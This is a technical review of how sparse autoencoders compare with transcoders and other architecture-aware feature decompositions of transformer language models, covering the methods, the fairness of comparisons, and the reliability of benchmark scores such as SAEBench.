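# Architecture-aware versus purely post hoc feature decompositions of transformers: the empirical comparisons

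## What is being compared: features from activations alone and features that use the model's structure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal computation. They mostly study transformers, the architecture behind current language models. As a transformer processes text, it produces long vectors of numbers called activations. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person, so researchers look for ways to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few parts that are easier to interpret.

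The standard tool for decomposing activations into features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. It is trained only on activations from one point in the model. Other methods also use information about how the model produced those activations or what it does with them afterward. Since 2024, several groups have trained both kinds on the same models and compared the results.

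### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output, every position carries a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer $\ell$ as two additions to that vector:

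$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The starting vector $h_0$ is the token's embedding, and after the last layer $L$ a fixed matrix $W_u$, the unembedding, gives the logits $y = W_u h_L$. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to. The better a key matches, the more of the value at that key's position the head copies to the query's position.

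The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = b_2 + \sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_{1,i})\, v_i ,$$

with $w_i$ a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ a column of $W_2$. Each neuron checks for one direction in its input and adds another direction to the output. It is worth keeping this form in mind, because the methods below nearly all imitate it.

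Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP layers up to that point. An MLP output, by contrast, comes from a single component.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early work interpreted individual neurons, the obvious unit. This is difficult because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

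The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can be assigned directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is present at a time, projecting onto its direction gives 1 and projecting onto either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. Two neurons can then represent three features without confusion, but each neuron helps represent more than one feature. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model could represent many more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once.

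Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features, and note that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. So an interpretable decomposition does not by itself show that the model stores its information that way.

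### Sparse dictionaries and the sparse autoencoder

If the model does add up a few active features per token, the natural thing to look for is a sparse dictionary: a matrix $D$ with many more columns than the activation has dimensions, such that $x \approx Dz$ for each activation $x$, with almost all entries of $z$ equal to zero. Older dictionary methods search for a new $z$ for every $x$, which is too slow for language models. An SAE learns an encoder that predicts $z$ in one step. The version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, take as standard is

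$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which training averages over many tokens. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations and pushes most of them to zero. It substitutes for penalising the number of active latents, whose average per token is called L0, because a count has zero gradient almost everywhere and so can't guide gradient descent.

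The L1 penalty penalizes the size of a feature's activation as well as its presence, so the SAE learns activations that are too small, a bias called shrinkage. Training code also has to keep the length of the decoder columns fixed. Otherwise the SAE can reduce the penalty by making $z$ small and the columns long, without making $z$ any sparser.

Many recent experiments use TopK instead. The encoder keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

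$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

This fixes the number of active latents directly and removes the cause of shrinkage. In *Sparse Transformer*, for example, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) fit 8,192 latents to 256-dimensional vectors and let eight be active at once.

Neither loss uses anything from the model except its activations, so an SAE would train the same way on vectors from any other source. A low loss also does not guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Identifiability is another problem, because when the true directions overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector and so have the same reconstruction error.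 This is the best reason for using more of the model. The extra information might rule out some of the decompositions that fit the activations equally well, but whether it rules out the right ones has to be tested.

### The transcoder

Of the architecture-aware methods, the transcoder is the closest to an SAE. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a sparse network to predict an MLP layer's output from its input $x_{\text{in}}$.

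$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{in}})-\hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

TopK can replace the ReLU and the penalty here, as in an SAE. The architecture is the same as an SAE's, including the shapes of the matrices, and only the input and the target output are different.

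| Method | The encoder reads | The decoder must match |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP output | MLP output |
| SAE on MLP inputs | MLP input | MLP input |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output |

In practice, the recipes are also nearly identical. The transcoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, use the same recipe as its MLP-output SAEs except for one bias term in the encoder and a detail of how the activations are scaled.

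The formal change is small, but it alters what a given reconstruction error means. An SAE's input is the same activation it has to reconstruct, so it only has to pass that activation through the sparse bottleneck, whereas a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input. The advantage of a transcoder is that each latent has the form of an MLP neuron, with one direction it detects and another it adds, so the whole transcoder amounts to a wider and much sparser MLP.

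Sparsity makes that imitation harder. With only $K$ latents active, the transcoder behaves locally like a low-rank linear map, while the real MLP's map has fairly high rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compensate by adding a dense linear path, $W_{\text{skip}}x_{\text{in}}$, to the output, and call the result a skip transcoder.

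### Five ways to use the model

A component's input-output map, which transcoders use, is one of five kinds of information that an SAE does without.

A method can also use the effect on the model's output. An end-to-end SAE keeps the equations of an ordinary SAE but changes the loss. The training code puts the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and penalises the difference between the new next-token probabilities $\hat{p}$ and the original $p$, usually as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p})$. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses the method as a baseline and credits it to Braun and colleagues. Unlike a reconstruction loss, this loss depends on how errors affect the model's later computation. An ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss penalises two errors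 of equal length equally, even if one of them has no effect on any later layer.

With attention, the extra information is about pairs of positions. Before softmax, the score that a head gives to position $s$ when it works on position $t$ is proportional to $h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ into terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ splits the score into a sum:

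$$h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot h_t)(v_k\cdot h_s).$$

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for features among the singular vectors of heads. Each term in a head's singular value decomposition pairs a direction at one position with a direction at another. An SAE decomposes the activations at each position separately, so it doesn't capture which directions a head matches with each other. This is also true of SAEs trained on attention outputs, which use only the vectors at one site and are therefore still purely post hoc.

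Methods that use several layers at once can follow a feature through the model. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at each layer, and a latent that reads at layer $s$ can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. In the notation of Kaneko and colleagues, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s\to\ell}\, a^{(s)},$$

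where $a^{(s)}$ holds the latents of layer $s$. A CLT can therefore represent a feature once, where separate SAEs would have to find it again at each layer. The price is size. For a model with 12 layers it needs 12 encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices, 90 in all, against 24 for a set of per-layer transcoders of the same width.

Other methods use depth with less compute. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts a layer's activation from an earlier layer by linear regression, then trains the SAE only on what the regression misses. It argues that SAEs trained separately spend capacity relearning what the residual stream carries forward. A crosscoder encodes the activations of several layers into one shared set of latents and decodes them back to each layer. It is a borderline case because it fits only activations, but it counts as architecture-aware here because it combines sites that an SAE would treat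 as unrelated.

The last kind of information is the weights themselves. The simplest method that uses them takes the model's own neurons as the dictionary, which requires no training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this with "sign-split" neurons, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. The directions $w_i$ and $v_i$ are then the ones the model computes with, whereas an SAE estimates its directions from data. The neurons may still be hard for a person to interpret, because they can be polysemantic.

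These kinds overlap. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses MLP input-output maps as well as depth, and the singular vectors of an attention head are computed directly from its weights.

### What "purely post hoc" means

In ordinary usage, every method above is post hoc, because researchers apply it to an already trained model. The alternative is to build a model that is easier to interpret from the start. One example is the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, a small language model with a TopK step inside each MLP that lets only a handful of neurons fire per token.

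"Purely post hoc" therefore refers more narrowly to methods fitted only to activations from one site. Researchers routinely put an SAE's reconstructions back into the model to measure how much the model's predictions suffer, but the SAE still counts as purely post hoc because this happens after training and does not shape the latents. An SAE trained with this measurement in its loss is an end-to-end SAE.

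### Where the autoencoder sits

"Final-layer SAE" suggests an SAE trained on $h_L$, the last state of the residual stream before the unembedding. Most published comparisons use SAEs trained elsewhere in the model. Paulo and colleagues train SAEs on MLP outputs. Dunefsky and colleagues use MLP outputs for one part of their comparison and the MLP inputs of layer 15 of Pythia-410M for another. For their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, but at middle layers (layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 in Pythia-160M). Korznikov and colleagues chose the middle layer of their five-layer model, reasoning that early layers deal with surface statistics and late ones with next-token prediction.

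A brief search found no comparison on the last residual state alone. The closest work is by Kaneko and colleagues, who replace the state after each layer in turn and measure the change in the model's output. The last state is one term in their average over all layers.

This limits what the existing results can say about a final-layer SAE in the literal sense, because some of the extra information looks different at that point. No layers remain after $h_L$. If a reconstruction is off by $e$, the logits are off by exactly $W_u e$ (again ignoring normalisation), and for small errors

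$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(W_u e),$$

the variance of the logit errors when each token counts according to its probability. An end-to-end loss at the last state is thus close to a squared error with different weights, whereas in a middle layer it depends on everything the later layers compute. The gap between an SAE and an end-to-end SAE could well be smaller at the end of the model, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

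Transcoders raise a different difficulty, because $h_L$ is a running total and not the output of any one component. Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to the skip path of a skip transcoder makes it predict the whole residual stream after the MLP instead of just the MLP's output. This makes a last-layer comparison feasible.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first thing to match is the site, but transcoders and SAEs cannot match completely, because a transcoder maps one space to another while an SAE stays in one. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore used two sets of SAEs. When human raters judged latents by the texts that activate them, the SAEs were on MLP inputs, because only the encoder determines when a latent fires and the transcoder's encoder takes MLP inputs. To measure damage to the model's predictions, they used SAEs on MLP outputs. The choice of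 site can also improve a method's score without changing any latent. In the conversion to the residual stream just described, the absolute error stays the same, but the target usually varies much more, so a score that divides error by variance improves.

Dictionary size matters because more latents generally allow better reconstruction. But methods with the same number of latents can have different numbers of parameters, since a skip transcoder has an extra dense matrix and a CLT has many extra decoders. Kaneko and colleagues give their CLT the same width per layer as the other methods and state that they do not match parameter counts.

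L0 needs at least as much care. Many scores change with sparsity whatever the method, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several versions with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. L0 is easy to match with TopK, but with a sparsity penalty, researchers have to tune the penalty's strength until the values agree. Kaneko and colleagues did this for their CLT, matching L0 to within 5%. Even matched values can be misleading for methods that span layers. If 32 latents are active per layer, a per-layer transcoder builds each MLP output from 32 terms, while a CLT can use up to 320 for the tenth layer.

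It is easy in principle to train every method on the same number of tokens, and Paulo and colleagues use 8 billion for each. This is harder with methods that train in stages. Kaneko and colleagues propose one in which the latents of each layer learn to predict those of the next, and it trains on the same billion tokens twice, while the baselines train on them once. Methods trained on equal tokens can also need very different amounts of computation, since an end-to-end SAE has to send gradients back through the language model. On GPT-2 Large, their end-to-end SAE took 8.4 hours to train on one processor, and their ordinary SAE took 2.1 hours.

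The methods being compared should use the same sparsity mechanism. An L1 penalty shrinks feature activations and TopK does not, so if a new method with TopK beats an old SAE with L1, part of the gain may come from the switch to TopK rather than from using the model's structure. Dunefsky and colleagues used L1 for their transcoders and Paulo and colleagues used TopK, which is one reason not to compare numbers across the two papers.

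The remaining factor, the training objective, is hard to hold constant because architecture-aware methods often work by changing it. At best, an experimenter can change one part of it and keep the rest. Kaneko and colleagues include such a control. It starts from the same half-trained network as their own method and follows the same second-stage schedule, but its target is the next layer's activations instead of the next layer's latents.

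## How decompositions are scored and how reliable the scores are

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check a decomposition against the right answer and rely on proxy measures instead. Some measure how well the decomposition reconstructs the activations. Others test whether a reader can tell what a latent responds to, or whether the latents match concepts labelled in advance. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, and two of the popular measures turn out to be close to useless.

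### Reconstruction and its effect on the model

The basic measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\mathbb{E}[y]\|^2}.$$

Here $y$ is the target the method tries to match, which is the activation itself for an SAE and the MLP's output for a transcoder. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting the average. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is $1-\mathrm{FVU}$.

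A few tokens can dominate explained variance because in many transformers some tokens, often the first in the text, have activations far larger than the rest. Suppose one token in a hundred lies at a squared distance of 9,900 from the mean and the other 99 lie at 100. That one token then accounts for half of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 40% of the variance in the other 99 still has an explained variance of 80%. Karvonen and colleagues exclude the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text from all their evaluations, so their scores are not comparable with scores from code that keeps those tokens.

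Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The calculation needs three cross-entropy losses: $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the untouched model, $H^*$ for the model running on the reconstruction, and $H_0$ for the model with the activation set to zero. SAEBench reports "loss recovered":

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

If the original loss is 3.0, the zero-ablated loss is 8.0 and the patched loss is 3.1, then loss recovered is $(3.1-8.0)/(3.0-8.0) = 98\%$. The same patch increases the downstream loss by 0.1, or 3.3% of the original loss, and raises perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 10.5%. The patch looks nearly lossless at 98% mainly because deleting the activation increases the loss so much.

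The choice of site matters for the same reason. If deleting a single MLP's output raised the loss only to 3.2, the same patched loss of 3.1 would count as 50% recovered. Loss recovered is therefore a poor way to compare a residual-stream SAE with an MLP transcoder, and the raw increase in loss is safer.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so a patched model can shuffle probability among all the other tokens at no cost. KL divergence counts those changes too. SAEBench normalises it in the same spirit as the loss:

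$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ablated}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{SAE}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ablated}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})}.$$

The patched distribution comes first here, but the original usually comes first in the end-to-end training loss. The two orders give different values when the distributions are far apart.

### Whether a reader can tell what a latent responds to

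Automated interpretability replaces the human reader with a language model. One model sees texts that activate a latent and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. A second model, the judge, then has to use that explanation on new text. There are three common versions of the task:

- Detection: the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fires.
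- Simulation: the judge predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.

Detection requires the least compute, but it doesn't show whether an explanation identifies the right word or only the right kind of document. Fuzzing and simulation test this more directly.

SAEBench uses detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on 1,000 latents per SAE. For each latent, the judge gets 14 passages: ten random ones, two with the highest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is only about 0.13 above that baseline. It isn't comparable with 0.84 on a test where half the passages activate the latent, because the same judge would be right only 50% of the time there.

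All three scores depend on both the latent and its explanation, so a latent that follows a clear pattern can score poorly because the first model failed to put the pattern into words. Intruder detection avoids this problem by not using an explanation. The judge sees several passages that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. A variant that takes less compute replaces the judge with a text-embedding model and checks whether activating passages lie closer to each other than to random ones. Neither method tests whether the pattern can be put into words.

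### Whether latents match known concepts

The other scores in SAEBench start from concepts that people have already labelled.

**Sparse probing** measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The method averages each latent's activation over a text, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a logistic regression on those $k$ alone. The score is the regression's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5.

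**Feature absorption** is a failure that sparsity encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can save an active latent if its "pig" latent also carries the mammal direction and its "mammal" latent stays silent on pigs. The "mammal" latent then has unpredictable gaps. SAEBench measures this with first letters of words. It trains an ordinary probe to find the direction $p$ for "starts with S", uses sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter, and looks at tokens where those latents account for less of $p$ than the activation contains. The score for such a token is

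$$\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p+\sum_{i\in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p},$$

where $a_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ its direction. Published charts show one minus the average, so that higher is better.

**RAVEL** tests causal editing. The experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the latent values selected by a trained mask from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay unchanged, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained as an upper reference reached 0.87.

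**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** starts with one probe per class, for example one for each of five professions. The code zeroes the $N$ latents most relevant to one class and measures the accuracy of every probe. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's own probe minus the average loss of the others. If the "dentist" probe loses 12 points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.10. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign.)

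**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The code then zeroes the $N$ latents most tied to gender and tests the probe on balanced data:

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the oracle is a probe trained directly on profession. If accuracy goes from 60% to 74% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is 0.40.

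The **unlearning** evaluation tests whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. The code finds latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The score comes from the setting with the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions, among those that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the available test sets for unlearning to be measured, so the score relies on that set alone.

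### Better reconstruction does not bring better scores elsewhere

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Earlier papers had mostly judged new designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether gains on that measure carry over to the other tests and found that they often don't.

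The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which splits its latents into nested groups, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors. General concepts tend to end up in the small inner groups, where they contribute to every reconstruction, and later, more specific latents are less likely to absorb them.

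Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. (BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary by token.) But at L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead grew with dictionary size. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and detection for every kind of SAE. Most kinds got worse on absorption and SCR, but Matryoshka SAEs held steady on absorption and generally improved on SCR.

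The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for tests of this kind. That is a problem for comparing transcoders with SAEs, because researchers often use small Pythia models to do it.

The ranking of methods also depends on sparsity. Low L0 tends to help detection, while RAVEL and TPP scores are better at L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. The plain ReLU SAE, the weakest at reconstruction, had the best single-latent probing scores when its L0 was above 200. Quite different methods can therefore look best, depending on which L0 and score a paper reports.

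### Tests where the true features are known

Synthetic data with known features lets researchers check whether the reconstruction or the concept scores are closer to the truth, which nobody can do on a real model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations by adding up known directions. There are 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many of the features form trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, and frequencies range from very common to rare. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because an SAE on a real model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

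Two measures compare the latents with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true feature directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

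The results showed the same split that SAEBench had found. Over five training seeds, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, with F1 peaking around 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before searching the remainder for the next. This gave them the best explained variance but poor recovery of the true features.

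Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAEs, as expected, but rose for matching pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 dropped. The more flexible encoder used accidental overlaps between features to lower its error. So when a new method has a more flexible encoder or extra parameters, lower reconstruction error alone is weak evidence that it has found better features.

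Synthetic results depend on how the data is generated. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, giving every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When feature frequencies varied, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

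Both studies found that SAEs can reconstruct the data well without recovering its true features, but they disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. Nobody has isolated the cause. Hierarchy might explain the difference, since only the SynthSAEBench data have it, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same ranking when they varied the depth of their trees. The two tests also differ in dimension, feature overlap and dictionary size. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a method for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to their simple setup, because TopK had no such advantage on real activations.

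### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the suite. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. The audit covers detection, RAVEL, TPP, SCR, sparse probing and "sae-probes", a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 tasks and chooses its regularisation strength by cross-validation. It leaves out absorption and unlearning.

Chanin first tested repeatability by scoring one public Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Five-latent probing and RAVEL's disentanglement score varied by at most 0.3% of their value, while TPP with ten latents removed varied by 39%.

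A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Sparse probing with 16 latents ranked the SAEs much as MCC did, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the task. TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03. Oddly, its correlation was higher (0.42) on rare features that the SAEs had no room for. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Detection and RAVEL need real text and a real model, so Chanin couldn't check them this way. RAVEL's disentanglement score is very repeatable, but it is still unclear whether it measures the right thing.

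The last part of the audit followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. A useful score should rise as an SAE learns. TPP fell for all four whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 or 20 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results. Chanin also divided the gap between the four SAEs on each score by how much that score jumped between checkpoints. The ratio was about 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for detection.

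Separating similar SAEs was even harder. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Seven of the 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain: four basic training measures such as squared error, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. On nine scores, a different variant came first for each seed. This would happen by chance 38% of the time for any given score, so it illustrates the effect of the seed more than it proves it, but a researcher who trained each variant once would not have seen the winner change.

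Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, and the evidence supports this. Dropping them removes two of the five SAEBench metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs win. Matryoshka SAEs still win on probing, RAVEL and the unaudited absorption score, as well as on SynthSAEBench, so the general point about reconstruction still holds.

In a smaller experiment in the audit, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every latent had the wrong direction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the sae-probes and detection scores did not change, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and detection depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If a transcoder beats an SAE on either of them, its encoder has found clearer triggers in the MLP's input. Its higher score is not evidence about what its latents write to the output, which is the part that circuit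 analysis depends on.

### How much of a score comes for free

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well SAEs perform when their learning is restricted in one of three ways. The first version freezes the decoder directions at random values, and the second does the same with the encoder. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

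Their main claim is that these baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL, but no single baseline produced all three baseline scores. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
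|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

"Match" is too strong a word for these results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. Across three layers from two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

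The baselines are also less random than they sound. An SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its encoder, and the shuffling experiment showed that probing and detection scores depend only on the encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the proper control for those two scores, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on detection, in a balanced test where guessing gives 0.5. A soft-frozen decoder can also still learn a lot, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start.

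Chanin's audit uses a stricter control, an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and a threshold set to give the right L0. This random SAE scored 0.74 on sparse probing against 0.86 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.79 on detection, and 0.29 against 0.70 on RAVEL. Training therefore improved all three scores, but the random SAE still got about two thirds of the trained one's margin over guessing on sparse probing, and its detection score is about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

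Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs had detection scores only slightly below those of SAEs trained on the real model, but they were much worse at sparse probing. A high detection score shows that a latent has a recognisable pattern, but that pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

The weaker version of the claim by Korznikov and colleagues holds up well: a good score alone doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and papers should report a random baseline next to it. They did not run their baselines on transcoders or crosscoders, so it is still unclear how much of a transcoder's score a random baseline would match.

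### How large a gap has to be

Chanin uses the repeatability results to set a minimum gap for comparing two SAEs that have each been scored once. The gap is 3.9 times the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one SAE, which corresponds to 95% confidence. It is too small for most purposes because it ignores variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues give standard deviations over three seeds for trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and multiplying those by 3.9 gives a second, rough minimum gap.

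| Score | Gap that clears evaluation noise | Rough gap that also clears training noise |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | no figure | 0.004 |
| Detection, 1,000 latents | 0.016 | no figure |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | 0.06–0.11 |
| sae-probes, 1 or 5 latents | 0.004–0.008 | no figure |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | 0.04–0.19 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.075 | no figure |
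| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | don't use |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.04 (the score itself was 0.025) | don't use |

The right-hand column applies when each method has been trained only once. Its figures are approximate because they rest on three seeds per SAE. With three runs per method, Chanin's formula lowers the multiplier from 3.9 to about 2.3, so single-latent probing would need a gap of about 0.06 to 0.07. With five runs, the multiplier falls to about 1.5. (The paper gives 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, which don't follow from the formula.)

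For detection scores, the number of latents matters as much as the number of runs. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, so with 200 latents, two scores must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. The random-baseline study used 200 latents and a single run, and its scores of 0.87 and 0.90 differ by slightly less than that.

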